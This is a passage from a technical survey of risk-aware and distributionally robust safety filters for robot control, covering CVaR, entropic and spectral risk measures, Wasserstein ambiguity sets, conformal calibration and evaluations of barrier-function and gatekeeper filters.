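where E denotes the average over outcomes. As z rises, the first term grows at rate 1 and the second shrinks at rate P(Z > z)/δ. The two balance when P(Z > z) = δ, which makes z the VaR, and the second term is then the average excess over it. An optimiser can treat z as one more variable and choose it together with the plan. If simulated futures represent the distribution, each maximum becomes two linear inequalities, which is how Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions*, build their safety filter.

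CVaR, the average of the worst 5% of losses, is at least as large as VaR, the smallest of those losses. So if CVaR is at most zero, VaR is too, and the chance constraint holds. The reverse is false, since the fast plan satisfies the chance constraint but has a positive CVaR.

CVaR adds information only when the shape of the loss tail can vary. For a Gaussian loss the shape is fixed, so the CVaR constraint is just a stricter chance constraint. At δ = 5%, it requires a margin of 2.06 standard deviations instead of 1.64, which reduces the violation probability to about 2%. *Risk Aware Safe Control with Multi-Modal Sensing for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) warns that a risk tolerance of 5% does not mean the system runs a 5% risk.

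Entropic risk uses every outcome but gives large losses exponentially more weight:

R(Z) = (1/θ) · ln E[exp(θZ)].

R approaches the average loss as the risk parameter θ approaches zero, and the worst case as θ grows. A related measure, entropic value-at-risk, uses the θ that gives the tightest bound of this kind at a given δ. According to *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024), entropic value-at-risk is never smaller than CVaR. For a Gaussian loss and δ = 5%, it is 2.45 standard deviations above the mean.

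Spectral risk measures are weighted averages of the loss quantiles, in which a worse quantile never gets less weight than a better one. CVaR is the special case that gives the worst fraction δ of losses a weight of 1/δ and the rest zero. The Wang measure's weights rise smoothly, at a rate set by γ. With γ = 1.5, the 3% chance of an intrusion counts as 35%. The table applies these measures to both plans, with losses in metres.

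| Measure | Slow plan | Fast plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | −0.39 | −0.34 |
| VaR, δ = 5% | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| CVaR, δ = 5% | −0.10 | 0.74 |
| Entropic risk, θ = 1 per metre | −0.38 | −0.24 |
| Entropic risk, θ = 5 per metre | −0.34 | 0.80 |
| Wang measure, γ = 1.5 | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| Worst case | 0.10 | 1.50 |

None of these measures can account for severity that the loss leaves out. The common margin h = d² − 0.6², where d is the distance between two centres, never falls below −0.36 and does not depend on speed. A gentle touch and a full-speed crash both give h = 0 at contact. A designer who wants to distinguish them has to include impact speed in the loss.

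### Axioms for a robot's risk measure

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, ask which measures a robot may reasonably use. They imagine a certification agency that demands a deposit before a robot goes into service, large enough to satisfy the agency that the owner can cover the damage. The risk is the size of that deposit, and four axioms make it coherent:

- A robot that costs at least as much as another in every outcome needs at least as large a deposit (monotonicity).
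- A certain extra cost raises the deposit by exactly that cost (translation invariance).
- Doubling every cost doubles the deposit (positive homogeneity).
- Two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits (subadditivity).

Majumdar and Pavone add two axioms: when costs always rise and fall together, the risk of their sum must equal the sum of their risks, and the risk of a cost must depend only on its distribution. The measures that satisfy all six axioms are exactly the spectral risk measures, each of which is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. Any coherent risk measure equals the worst-case expected cost over a set of reweighted distributions.

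They argue for the axioms mainly by showing what goes wrong without them. A popular rule in robotics adds the variance of the cost to its average. Suppose one controller has a cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and another has a cost of 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same four situations. The second never has a lower cost, but its score under the rule is 3.44 and the first's is 3.75, so the robot picks the second. VaR can fail more dangerously. At a level of 30%, it gives a lower risk for costs of 1, 1.99 and ten billion, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, than for costs of 1, 2 and 3 with the same probabilities.

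VaR also violates subadditivity. If each of two independent robots has a 4% chance of an accident, each has a VaR of zero at δ = 5%. The chance of at least one accident is 7.8%, so the pair has a positive VaR. In 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision changed its guidelines on market risk to replace VaR with CVaR.

The argument for monotonicity is strong, since it is hard to defend a robot that prefers an option that is certain to be worse. The argument for subadditivity is weaker. Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt that diversification is meaningful for a humanoid robot whose cost is the sum of its torso tilt and gaze error, because the robot cannot perform one task without the other. They also start by assuming that all costs are in money, which requires someone to put a price on injuries.

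The axioms do not determine the risk level either. CVaR satisfies them at both δ = 50% and δ = 0.1%, and a pedestrian and the owner of a delivery robot may want different levels. Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning the measure from how people judge risk in the same task. This would reproduce those people's preferences but would not settle whose preferences should count.

### Preferences that reverse over time

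At the next corner, a robot will learn whether a worker is standing at a bench or walking about, which are equally likely. If the worker is standing, the robot will certainly pass 0.1 m outside the protected zone. If the worker is walking, the robot will stay 1 m outside the zone with probability 95% and go 1 m into it with probability 5%. At δ = 10%, the CVaR of the distance into the zone is −0.1 m if the worker is standing and 0 m if the worker is walking, so the robot would accept the plan in either case. Before the corner, however, the worst 10% of outcomes consists of the 1 m intrusions, which have a total probability of 2.5%, and passes 0.1 m outside the zone, which make up the other 7.5%. Their average is 0.175 m, so the robot rejects the plan.

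The remedy is to apply the measure step by step. The robot computes CVaR for each of the two situations after the corner, then takes the CVaR of those two results. This gives 0, so the robot accepts the plan. A nested measure is time consistent, which means that if one plan is no riskier than another under it in every later situation, that plan is also no riskier now.

Nesting CVaR step by step produces a number that is hard to interpret, as both Majumdar and Pavone and *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) point out. Three nested steps at δ = 10% can put all the weight on one path in a thousand, so a moderate level becomes extremely cautious over a long plan. A designer cannot avoid this by finding a better way to split CVaR into steps. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, recall that among coherent measures that depend only on the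 distribution, only the average and the worst case split into steps of the same kind without changing their value. Entropic risk also splits exactly, because a robot can average exponentials one step at a time, but it isn't coherent, because doubling all losses does not double it.

Nested CVaR ignores improvements outside the tail, so two policies can have the same value at the start even though one acts needlessly badly later. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) therefore notes that nesting does not make every optimal policy time consistent. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) proves that when CVaR is instead applied once to the total loss, there may be no single policy that tracks its remaining risk level and is optimal for all starting levels.

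The nested version is the natural choice for a safety filter, which decides again at every step. Someone certifying a whole journey would probably find a single CVaR of the journey's loss easier to judge.

### Penalty or constraint

A planner can put the risk into its objective and minimise

task cost + price × CVaR(Z).

Suppose the slow plan takes ten seconds longer and the objective includes a penalty of 1 per second. The two plans differ in CVaR by 0.84 m, so the robot takes the fast plan whenever the CVaR penalty is below about 12 per metre. If a deadline raises the time penalty to 10 per second, the robot takes the slow plan only when the CVaR penalty exceeds 119 per metre. Penalising CVaR therefore makes safety depend on how much the task is worth, and a designer who changes the reward also changes the risk. Under the constraint CVaR(Z) ≤ 0, the robot rejects the fast plan however large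 the time penalty is.

A penalty suits losses that the owner can pay for, such as wear or wasted energy, and it never makes the planning problem infeasible. By itself, however, it doesn't limit the probability or size of a violation. In *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control*, Singh, Chow and colleagues (2017) minimise a nested risk of the accumulated cost. Their controller can optimise for anything from the average to the worst case, and they prove that it stabilises linear systems with random multiplicative disturbances.

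When a constraint is impossible to satisfy, engineers often add slack variables, as Lindemann and colleagues did for their simulated car. This turns the constraint into a penalty with a very large weight.

### A barrier filter with CVaR

Ahmadi, Xiong and Ames (2020), in *Risk-Averse Planning via CVaR Barrier Functions*, apply the constraint to every control command. Their version of the barrier condition requires

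CVaR(−h(xₜ₊₁)) ≤ −c · h(xₜ),

where c lies between 0 and 1. Over the worst fraction δ of possible next states, the margin must on average be at least c times the present one.

If the condition holds at every step, the guarantee follows by induction. After one step, the average margin in the tail is at least c·h(x₀). Monotonicity lets the designer apply CVaR to both sides of the condition for the second step, and positive homogeneity moves c outside, which gives c²·h(x₀). After t steps, the nested CVaR of the margin is at least cᵗ·h(x₀), so it never becomes negative. This bounds only the nested CVaR, and each step may still fail with probability up to δ.

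Ahmadi and colleagues tested the filter on a detailed simulation of the two-legged robot Cassie, whose nominal controller did not account for a wall ahead. They collected the errors of a simplified walking model over several hours of simulation and treated them as uniformly distributed over the observed range. With δ = 0.999, which makes the risk measure almost a plain average, the robot stopped at the wall but crossed the safety boundary, while with δ = 0.1 it did not cross it.

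These are single illustrative runs, so they don't provide a failure rate. The CVaR formula printed in the paper has a sign error and averages the highest margins instead of the lowest. The code probably used the correct sign, which appears in Wang and colleagues' 2025 paper, because the simulated robot became more careful at the smaller δ.

In that paper, Wang and colleagues examined the choice of δ by simulating a robot crossing a 12 m by 12 m room among five moving obstacles that did not steer around it. With δ fixed at 1%, the filter ran out of permitted inputs in 119 of 120 runs. With δ fixed at 99%, the robot reached its goal in 57.5% of runs and collided in 10.8%. When the filter instead used the smallest δ that left a permitted input, up to a cap, and kept a larger safety distance around approaching obstacles, the robot reached its goal in 91.7% of runs and collided in 5.8%.

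Much of this gain came from the larger safety distance. With that distance and δ fixed at 1%, the robot succeeded in 68.1% of runs and collided in 0.7%. Adapting δ therefore turned many runs that would have ended up with no permitted input into successes, and some into collisions. If the robot has a safe way to stop, a fixed δ with that stop as a backup may well be the better design.

*DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, with 20 obstacles that might each continue forward or swerve to either side. A plain barrier filter that ignored uncertainty succeeded in 57.0% of runs, the CVaR filter with a fixed risk level in 54.6%, and the adaptive rule from the earlier paper in 52.0%. A neural network trained together with the filter to set the nominal command, the risk levels and the extra safety distance succeeded in 97.0%.

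Removing parts of this system shows that little of the result depends on adapting the risk levels. Without any safety layer, the network succeeded in 80.4% of runs. Adding the filter with a fixed risk level and distance raised this to 84.8%, learning the distance raised it to 92.0%, and learning the risk levels added the last five points.

The formal guarantee is very weak at the settings used. At each step, the risk levels may add up to 0.5, and a seven-second run has 70 steps, so the guaranteed probability of a safe run is close to zero. Limiting the risk over the whole run to 5% would require a total of about 0.07% per step. The simulator also gave the filter the true distribution of obstacle motion, and slack variables relaxed the constraint when no input satisfied it. The success rate is evidence for the trained system in that simulator, and the theorem adds almost nothing to that evidence.

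### A filter with exponential risk

Lederer, Noorani and Krause (2025), in *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems*, use entropic risk for several robots whose dynamics are unknown. They assume a known probability distribution over possible dynamics, such as a Gaussian process supplies. The average in the risk measure then covers both noise and ignorance of the model. Their condition is

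R(−h(x⁺)) ≤ −(c · h(x) + m),

where x⁺ is the next state and m an additional margin. They obtain h by reinforcement learning, as a threshold minus the expected future safety cost under a cautious policy.

The exponential form gives a direct bound on the violation probability. Whenever h(x⁺) is negative, exp(−θh(x⁺)) is greater than 1. Therefore

P(h(x⁺) < 0) ≤ E[exp(−θh(x⁺))] ≤ exp(−θ(c · h(x) + m)),

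and from any safe state the probability of failure in the next step is at most exp(−θm). Multiplying the success probabilities over K steps gives a total tolerance of

δ = 1 − (1 − exp(−θ(c · h(x₀) + m))) · (1 − exp(−θm))^(K−1).

A larger θ makes the bound stronger but the condition harder to meet. Suppose the next margin is Gaussian with a standard deviation σ of 0.2 m, and the designer accepts a failure probability of 0.1% per step. The measure adds θσ²/2 to the required clearance, and m has to be ln(1000)/θ. The total is 6.9 m with θ = 1 per metre and 2.1 m with θ = 100 per metre. The smallest total is 0.74 m, at a θ of about 19 per metre, compared with 0.62 m from the exact Gaussian quantile. The bound requires the extra 12 cm because it does not use the exact shape of the distribution, but a badly chosen θ adds far more.

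Each robot runs its own filter without knowing what the others will do next, so the filter first searches for an input that satisfies the condition even if the other robots choose the worst possible actions. If no such input exists, it stays close to the cautious policy. In simulations with two to four robots that had to avoid each other, violations fell as θ grew. The tracking error hardly changed for two or three robots and rose for four. In another test, two robots pulled a mass on springs, and the filter's results closely matched those of a central controller that coordinated the inputs.

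The experiments support the direction of the effect but not the bound. Lederer and colleagues set m to zero, and the formula then gives δ = 1 for any run longer than one step. They also estimated each exponential average from five samples. If a command has a 3% chance of a deep intrusion, five samples contain no intrusion 86% of the time, and the estimate then shows no danger at any θ.

### What the estimate has to provide

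A risk-sensitive layer needs more than a calibrated quantile. To use a quantile, the designer needs to know only how often errors exceed it. CVaR also requires knowing how large those errors are, and entropic risk requires an exponential average over all errors, which the largest ones can dominate.

Estimating the size of tail losses takes many samples. With 100 samples and δ = 1%, the CVaR estimate is the largest sampled loss. At δ = 5%, the tail contains five samples, but the safety layer would still wrongly approve the fast plan from the opening example about 19% of the time. The plan's true CVaR is 0.74, but the estimate is negative when fewer than two of the 100 simulated futures contain an intrusion, and the layer then approves the plan. With 1,000 futures, this error almost never happens.

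A few faulty records can cause the opposite error. Shapiro and Li prove that an arbitrarily small contamination of the distribution can move CVaR and similar coherent measures by any amount, whereas VaR changes little. If one record in 10,000 wrongly shows an error of 500 m, CVaR at δ = 1% rises by about 5 m. Some researchers consider this sensitivity an advantage, since a real catastrophe with that probability should matter. Nobody can tell from the statistics alone whether an extreme record is a sensor fault or a real error, so somebody has to inspect it or justify a physical limit on the loss.

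A smaller δ does not correct a distribution centred in the wrong place. Suppose a model places an obstacle 1.4 m from its true position and reports a standard deviation of 0.3 m. At δ = 10%, CVaR adds a margin of only 0.53 m. Covering the full error would require a δ of about three in a million, and the robot would then keep the same distance on the side where the error is harmless. Sung, Kim and Hovakimyan (2024), in *Addressing Behavior Model Inaccuracies for Safe Motion Control in Uncertain Dynamic Environments*, describe how such errors grow over a plan when a wrong model of an obstacle's behaviour bases each prediction on the last, until an unsafe path looks safe.

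### Conformal control of tail risk

*Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (Eom and Ersal, 2026) calibrates the tail from recorded prediction errors. The loss is the distance between the predicted and actual positions minus a buffer r, and the method looks for the smallest r at which the spectral risk of this loss is at most zero.

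They first rewrite spectral risk as an ordinary average in which each loss has a weight that depends on its rank. For CVaR at δ = 10%, the worst tenth of losses have a weight of 10 and the others zero. Conformal risk control can bound a weighted average, so they choose the smallest r for which

(w₁L₁(r) + … + wₙLₙ(r) + w_max · B) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + w_max) ≤ 0.

Here Lᵢ(r) and wᵢ are the loss and weight of calibration case i. The largest possible loss B replaces the new case's unknown loss, as in ordinary conformal risk control, and the largest weight w_max replaces its unknown weight. The Wang measure's weights have no upper limit, so Eom and Ersal cap the weights near the top and lower the permitted risk to compensate.

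For CVaR, the solution is approximately

r = average of the worst fraction δ of calibration errors + B/(nδ).

The last term is the extra margin the guarantee requires. With B = 5 m and 1,000 calibration cases, it is 5 cm at δ = 10%, 50 cm at δ = 1% and 5 m at δ = 0.1%. The bound on the loss, B, therefore matters a great deal when δ is small. Gaussian errors are unbounded, so Eom and Ersal restricted the positions in their first test to keep every loss within 5 m. A real system would need a physical basis for B, such as the range of its sensors.

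The planner then keeps a distance of r plus the obstacle's radius from the obstacle's predicted position. This is in effect constraint tightening, with r reflecting both the size and the frequency of the tail errors. Because r still doesn't depend on speed, the planner cannot get closer by approaching more slowly.

The guarantee assumes that calibration and deployment cases are exchangeable and that the designer knows the true distribution function of the loss, which determines the ranks. Eom and Ersal estimate that function from 100 separate cases, so the method as implemented is not strictly distribution-free. Using 1,000 cases instead made no meaningful difference in their test.

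In the first simulation, a vehicle had to pass two fixed obstacles, and its model misplaced each by an average of 1 m in each coordinate. The calibrated buffer was 2.25 m for CVaR at δ = 10% and 2.36 m for the Wang measure, and the vehicle avoided the obstacles with both buffers. A standard controller that computed CVaR at the same level from 100 samples of that inaccurate model hit them.

The second simulation had a moving obstacle, with predictions off by 0.5 m in each coordinate. Over 1,000 runs, the results were:

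| | CVaR from the wrong model | Conformal buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that avoided the obstacle | 67.5% | 100% |
| Runs that violated the risk constraint | 52.9% | 6.0% |
| Average computing time per plan | 104.9 ms | 49.9 ms |

The remaining 6.0% of violations do not contradict the theory, because the guarantee averages over all obstacle paths, while the violations were counted on each path separately. The planner also enforced the constraint only through a very large penalty.

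The comparison favours the conformal method because it used 1,000 recorded errors, while the other controller had none. A designer could also have found the constant offset from those records. Subtracting it before calibration would have reduced the buffer in the first simulation from 2.25 m to about 1.1 m. A designer should therefore correct a known bias first and use the buffer for the remaining error.

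## Distributionally robust constraints

Chance constraints and CVaR constraints both start from a single distribution of outcomes, and they can fail when that distribution is wrong. A distributionally robust constraint has to hold for every distribution Q in an ambiguity set:

min over Q in the set of Q(h ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where Q(h ≥ 0) is the probability of safety under Q. If the true distribution is in the set, the violation probability is at most δ, although the safety layer doesn't know which member is the true one. If a set built from data contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − β, the total violation probability is at most δ + β.

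CVaR is a worst case of this kind, equal to the highest average loss over all distributions that make no outcome more than 1/δ times as likely as the reference distribution does. These distributions can only reweight outcomes that are already possible under the reference distribution, which is why CVaR gave little protection against a misplaced obstacle.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, trace the approach to Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a seller should order when demand is uncertain. The approach became popular only decades later, with modern methods of robust optimisation.

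### What the common sets contain

In the earlier example of a robot near a wall, the position error has a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ of 0.2 m. If the error is Gaussian, a tolerance of 5% requires a margin of 0.33 m.

A moment set contains every distribution with a given mean and covariance, whatever its shape. The margin that covers all of them is σ√((1 − δ)/δ), or 0.87 m. In the worst case, 5% of errors are exactly 0.87 m and the rest are 0.05 m in the other direction. Real errors rarely look like this, and Chen and Doerschel (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies*, warn that moment sets may be overly conservative. A moment set can also be too narrow, because a side wind that shifts the mean error by 5 cm or a worn sensor that doubles the standard deviation produces a distribution outside it. Some moment sets allow a range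 of means and covariances that narrows as data accumulate, but Ham and Ahn (2025), in *DRO-EDL-MPC*, object that this approach needs an impractical number of samples.

A divergence set contains every distribution within a given f-divergence of a reference distribution P, like the chi-square set of Cauchois and colleagues. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average under Q of ln(density of Q / density of P). A robust chance constraint over all distributions within divergence r is equivalent to an ordinary chance constraint with a smaller tolerance p, which solves

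δ ln(δ/p) + (1 − δ) ln((1 − δ)/(1 − p)) = r.

For r = 0.1, a 5% tolerance becomes 0.27%, and a 1% tolerance becomes about one in six million. A Gaussian reference still gives a margin at that level, but no realistic dataset could confirm that the Gaussian describes such rare errors.

If the reference is a list of recorded errors, the KL set contains only reweighted versions of the list. With 1,000 records and a tolerance of 1%, the margin equals the largest recorded error, and every distribution in the set gives larger errors zero probability. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that a continuous true distribution is always outside such a set.

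The type-1 Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one into the other. A Wasserstein ball contains every distribution within a chosen distance, the radius, of a central one. A radius of 1 cm allows every error to change by 1 cm, or 1% of errors by 1 m, or one error in a thousand by 10 m. The ball therefore includes distributions with outcomes that nobody has recorded, provided those outcomes are rare or close to recorded ones. It excludes large changes that affect many cases. If ice adds a metre to every braking distance, the radius must be at least 1 m to cover the change.

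Allowing for rare large errors requires a much larger margin when the tolerance is small. In the wall example, a radius of 1 cm raises the margin for a 1% tolerance from 0.47 m to 1.53 m. The type-∞ distance limits the largest movement instead of the average one, so the margin grows by only 1 cm, but the ball excludes larger changes, however rare. *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) uses this contrast to show a limitation of type-1 balls, although researchers usually present the variety of distributions they contain as a strength. The Lévy–Prokhorov set that Aolaritei and colleagues use for robust quantiles allows a small change in most cases and an arbitrary change in a few.

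The table gives the margins for sets centred on the Gaussian distribution. The radii measure different things, so the margins cannot be used to rank the sets.

| Set | Margin, δ = 5% | Margin, δ = 1% | A shift outside the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian only | 0.33 m | 0.47 m | Any |
| Same mean and variance | 0.87 m | 1.99 m | Any constant bias |
| KL, radius 0.1 | 0.56 m | 1.02 m | A constant bias of 10 cm |
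| Wasserstein type-1, radius 1 cm | 0.61 m | 1.53 m | A constant bias of 2 cm |
| Wasserstein type-∞, radius 1 cm | 0.34 m | 0.48 m | One error in a million that grows by 2 cm |

### Computing the worst case

An ambiguity set usually contains infinitely many distributions, so a computer cannot check them one by one. Duality replaces the search over distributions with a search over a few numbers.

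For a moment set, the designer looks for a quadratic curve that is at least as high as the loss at every outcome. The curve's average depends only on the mean and covariance, so it is the same for every distribution in the set and is an upper bound on the expected loss under all of them. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, proves that under certain technical conditions the lowest such bound equals the worst-case expected loss. For the probability that an error e exceeds a margin t, the best curve is ((e + c)/(t + c))² with c = σ²/t. Its average is σ²/(σ² + t²), and setting this equal to δ gives the margin formula for moment sets.

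For a type-1 Wasserstein ball of radius r around n recorded outcomes ξ₁, …, ξₙ, the worst expected loss is

min over λ ≥ 0 of { λr + (1/n) Σ max over ξ of [ℓ(ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξᵢ‖] },

where ℓ is the loss and λ is a price per unit of distance. At a given price, each recorded outcome moves to wherever the increase in loss, minus the cost of moving, is greatest. A low price makes many moves worthwhile and a high price makes the allowance λr expensive, so the best price balances the two. The computer needs only one price and n separate searches.

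For a violation probability, the loss is 1 in the unsafe region and 0 elsewhere. If every recorded outcome is 0.5 m from the unsafe region and the Wasserstein radius is 1 cm, the optimal penalty on moving outcomes is 2 per metre. Moving an outcome into the unsafe region then incurs a penalty of 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the increase in loss, so the worst-case probability is 2 × 0.01 = 2%. An ordinary estimate from the same records would be zero.

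Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that for many common losses the problem is a convex program, and for some a linear one. The standard method had been global optimisation, which took a lot of computation and could miss the true worst case. If the loss consists of linear pieces and outcomes are unbounded, the worst case is the average loss over the records plus the radius r times the steepest slope. The worst case is finite only if the loss does not grow too fast. With squared error it is infinite for any positive radius, because moving a smaller fraction of the probability mass further away can raise the average loss without limit.

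The set of actions a planner can choose from under a robust chance constraint is generally not convex. Chen and Doerschel therefore require the worst-case CVaR to be at most zero. This condition implies the chance constraint and often reduces to an extra margin.

### Choosing the radius

The guarantee depends on the radius, which is the hardest part to justify. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn derive a radius for which the ball around n independent samples contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − β. For large n it is

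r = ( ln(c₁/β) / (c₂n) )^(1/max(m, 2)),

where m is the number of uncertain quantities, and c₁ and c₂ depend on m and on how quickly the tails of the true distribution fall off. The designer doesn't know those tails.

The exponent is an even greater difficulty because, when m is above 2, halving the radius takes 2ᵐ times as much data. That factor is 16 for the positions of two pedestrians at one moment (m = 4) and about a trillion for one pedestrian's path over 20 steps (m = 40).

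Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn themselves call this radius over-conservative in practice. The constants in the proof make the ball larger than necessary, the formula ignores what the data look like, and the bound on the cost may hold even when the true distribution is outside the ball. They recommend choosing the radius by resampling the data or by cross-validation, which tests candidate values on held-out records. A radius chosen this way may work well, but it lacks the formal guarantee.

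The formula also covers only sampling error. The radius it gives approaches zero as n grows, which is correct if deployment matches the data. Ten million braking records from dry roads would give a much smaller radius than a thousand, but the distribution on ice would be as far away as before. Because Wasserstein distances satisfy the triangle inequality, the designer can add a second radius for the shift, but has to estimate it from data on several environments or assume it.

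### Learning the centre and the radius

The ball can also be centred on a predicted distribution instead of the recorded data. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026) uses one model to predict this distribution and another to predict its distance from the true one. Split conformal prediction then corrects the predicted distance, using whole problems rather than single outcomes as calibration cases. The score for each past problem is the actual distance between the true and predicted distributions minus the predicted distance. If the problems are exchangeable, adding the conformal quantile of these scores to the predicted distance for a new problem gives a radius large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution with probability at least 1 − β.

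For every past problem, the method needs the true distribution, or at least an upper bound on its distance from the prediction. A simulator can supply this, but a robot's log contains only samples from that distribution.

Guo tested the method on stock-ordering problems like Scarf's and on simulated investment portfolios, with a target of 95%. The table shows how often each ball contained the true distribution.

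| Centre and radius | Stock orders: contained | Stock orders: average radius | Portfolios: contained | Portfolios: average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data, resampled radius | 91.1% | 6.5 | 0% | 0.03 |
| Learned, uncalibrated radius | 95.6% | 10.0 | 80.9% | 0.13 |
| Learned, conformal radius | 95.5% | 10.0 | 95.3% | 0.14 |
| Learned, fixed radius | 99.1% | 26.6 | 100% | 1.12 |

The portfolio figures use an approximate distance, which differed from the exact one by 25% on average in a small check. In these results, the balls with the resampled radius almost never contained the true distribution, yet their bound on the expected cost held in every test, as it did for the other three methods. A designer who needs a guarantee for one decision may therefore be able to use a much smaller radius than one who wants the ball to contain the true distribution.

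Better calibration did not improve the decisions. In the portfolio test, all four methods did about equally well. In the stock-ordering test, the three learned balls led to identical orders because the radius only adds a constant to the cost. Those orders were worse than the ones from the data-centred ball. This result probably does not apply to safety constraints, where a larger radius widens the margin and so changes the action.

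The learned radius also failed under distribution shift. In a further test with inputs like those in training, the balls contained the true distribution 94.7% of the time. The rates were 91.0% and 76.2% for two unfamiliar ranges of inputs, and 19.4% when the predictive model had the wrong form. In a sequence of 1,500 steps with an abrupt change, a fixed conformal radius reached 59.3%. An adaptive radius reached 94.9% overall but took 123 observations to recover after the change.

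### A barrier filter built from sensor data

Long, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Sensor-Based Distributionally Robust Control for Safe Robot Navigation in Dynamic Environments*, use a Wasserstein ball in a barrier function filter for robots that have no accurate map. For an input u, the barrier condition requires

g(u) = rate of change of h + α(h) ≥ 0.

This depends on the distance to the nearest obstacle, the direction in which that distance shrinks fastest, and the obstacle's motion, all of which are uncertain. The filter combines laser distance measurements with samples of the robot's possible position to obtain many values of g for each input. It then requires

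average of the worst fraction δ of these values ≥ (r/δ) · max(1, ‖u‖),

where ‖u‖ is the largest component of the input.

With r = 0.01 and δ = 10%, this average must be at least 0.1 for inputs up to 1 and at least 0.2 for an input of 2. A larger input needs a larger margin because it multiplies any error in the estimated direction. The condition is convex, so the filter can find the permitted input closest to the nominal one by solving a quadratic program. That input satisfies the robust chance constraint, but the CVaR approximation may exclude closer inputs that also satisfy it.

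Long, Yi and colleagues designed the filter for control at about 50 Hz, even though laser scans and position estimates arrive at only about 10 Hz, and they demonstrated it on a wheeled robot indoors and outdoors. The samples come from the robot's position estimator. If the estimator is overconfident, the samples are too close together, and the radius must be larger to compensate.

### Certifying the switch to a backup policy

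DRS-gatekeeper, the filter of Cherenson and colleagues, applies the robust constraint to whole simulated trajectories. Like the original gatekeeper, it looks for the latest safe switch to the backup policy. At each update it works as follows:

1. For each of M candidate switching times, draw N noise sequences from the nominal distribution and simulate the nominal policy up to the switch and the backup policy after it.
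2. For each simulation, find H, the smallest safety margin along the trajectory. H also includes a margin for ending inside the set where the backup policy can keep the system.
3. Count the simulations with H ≤ L·r, where r is the radius of the ambiguity set and the Lipschitz constant L limits how much H can change per unit of noise.
4. From this count k, compute an upper bound on the probability that H ≤ L·r. The bound is the largest q for which P(Binomial(N, q) ≤ k) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)^(1/M), where β is the accepted probability of a wrong certificate. The exponent 1/M accounts for testing M candidates.
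5. Choose the latest switching time whose bound is at most (δ − α)/(1 − α), where α is the probability that the backup policy later fails to keep the system safe. If no candidate passes, keep the previous switching time.

Comparing H with L·r covers every distribution in a type-∞ ball of radius r. For any distribution in the ball, each noise sequence can be paired with a nominal sequence at most r away. If the true sequence leads to a violation, its H is negative, so the paired nominal sequence has an H of at most L·r. The violation probability is therefore no higher than the nominal probability that H ≤ L·r, and the filter doesn't need to search for the worst distribution. The system can be nonlinear and the noise can enter it in any way, as long as a valid L is available.

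The theorem assumes that the radius r is known. It was known in the first experiment because Cherenson and colleagues made the nominal distribution by shifting every sample of the true noise by exactly r. A simulated vehicle that could not stop had to pass two obstacles from 25 random starting positions, with δ = 10%. The researchers counted a run as unsafe if the barrier filter or the tube MPC found no solution.

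| Method | Safe runs | Time to goal | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gatekeeper | 16% | 6.5 s | 15 ms |
| Model predictive shielding with sampling | 4% | 9.6 s | 10 ms |
| Tube MPC with a Wasserstein ball | 28% | 5.1 s | 7,326 ms |
| Barrier filter of Long, Yi and colleagues | 16% | 6.2 s | 26 ms |
| DRS-gatekeeper | 96% | 7.5 s | 20 ms |

The difference is large even for 25 runs, but the task suited DRS-gatekeeper. The tube MPC had to use a linearised model of the vehicle. The barrier filter accounts only for the present moment, which is a serious weakness for a vehicle that cannot stop. It also assumes that the input directly affects how fast the margin changes, which is not true when the margin is the distance to an obstacle and the input is an acceleration.

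In the second experiment, a simulated racing car drove half a lap of the Barcelona circuit at about 52 m/s, with model errors taken from recorded laps. In 50 trials, the filter raised the share of safe runs from 76% to 92%. Average speed fell by less than 2%, and the backup policy was active 2.3% of the time. The filter used L = 2 and r = 0.25, so a simulation counted as a failure if the car came within 0.5 m of the track's edge.

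This radius was probably too small for the theorem to apply. The simulated sensor error in the position of the track's edge had a standard deviation of 0.5 m and could reach 2 m, but the nominal distribution omitted it. A type-∞ ball of radius 0.25 around that distribution cannot contain a distribution with errors this large. The result therefore suggests that the filter can help when its assumption fails, but it does not test the guarantee.

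A simulated F-16 fighter jet then flew low through a narrow canyon, following a path planned with a simplified model that ignored wind. The filter raised the share of safe flights from 40% to 88% over 50 trials, while the average speed fell from 200 to 194 m/s and the average height rose by 21 m. Cherenson and colleagues designed the backup policies for the car and the jet by hand and did not verify that they keep the system safe indefinitely, so the guarantee covers only the simulated horizon, half a second for the car and about three seconds for the jet. Even with a verified backup, the guarantee applies to each certificate separately, so the risk over a whole flight can exceed δ.

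### A set that grows with perception uncertainty

An ambiguity set with a fixed radius gives the same protection whether or not the robot sees clearly. Ham and Ahn instead build the set from the output of the perception network. Their network uses evidential deep learning to estimate an obstacle's position and a distribution over the mean and variance of a Gaussian error. The set contains the Gaussians whose mean and variance lie in the region to which the network assigns 90% probability. This region should grow when the input is unfamiliar.

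The controller requires the worst CVaR over this set to be at most zero. A sufficient condition is to enlarge the obstacle along each axis by

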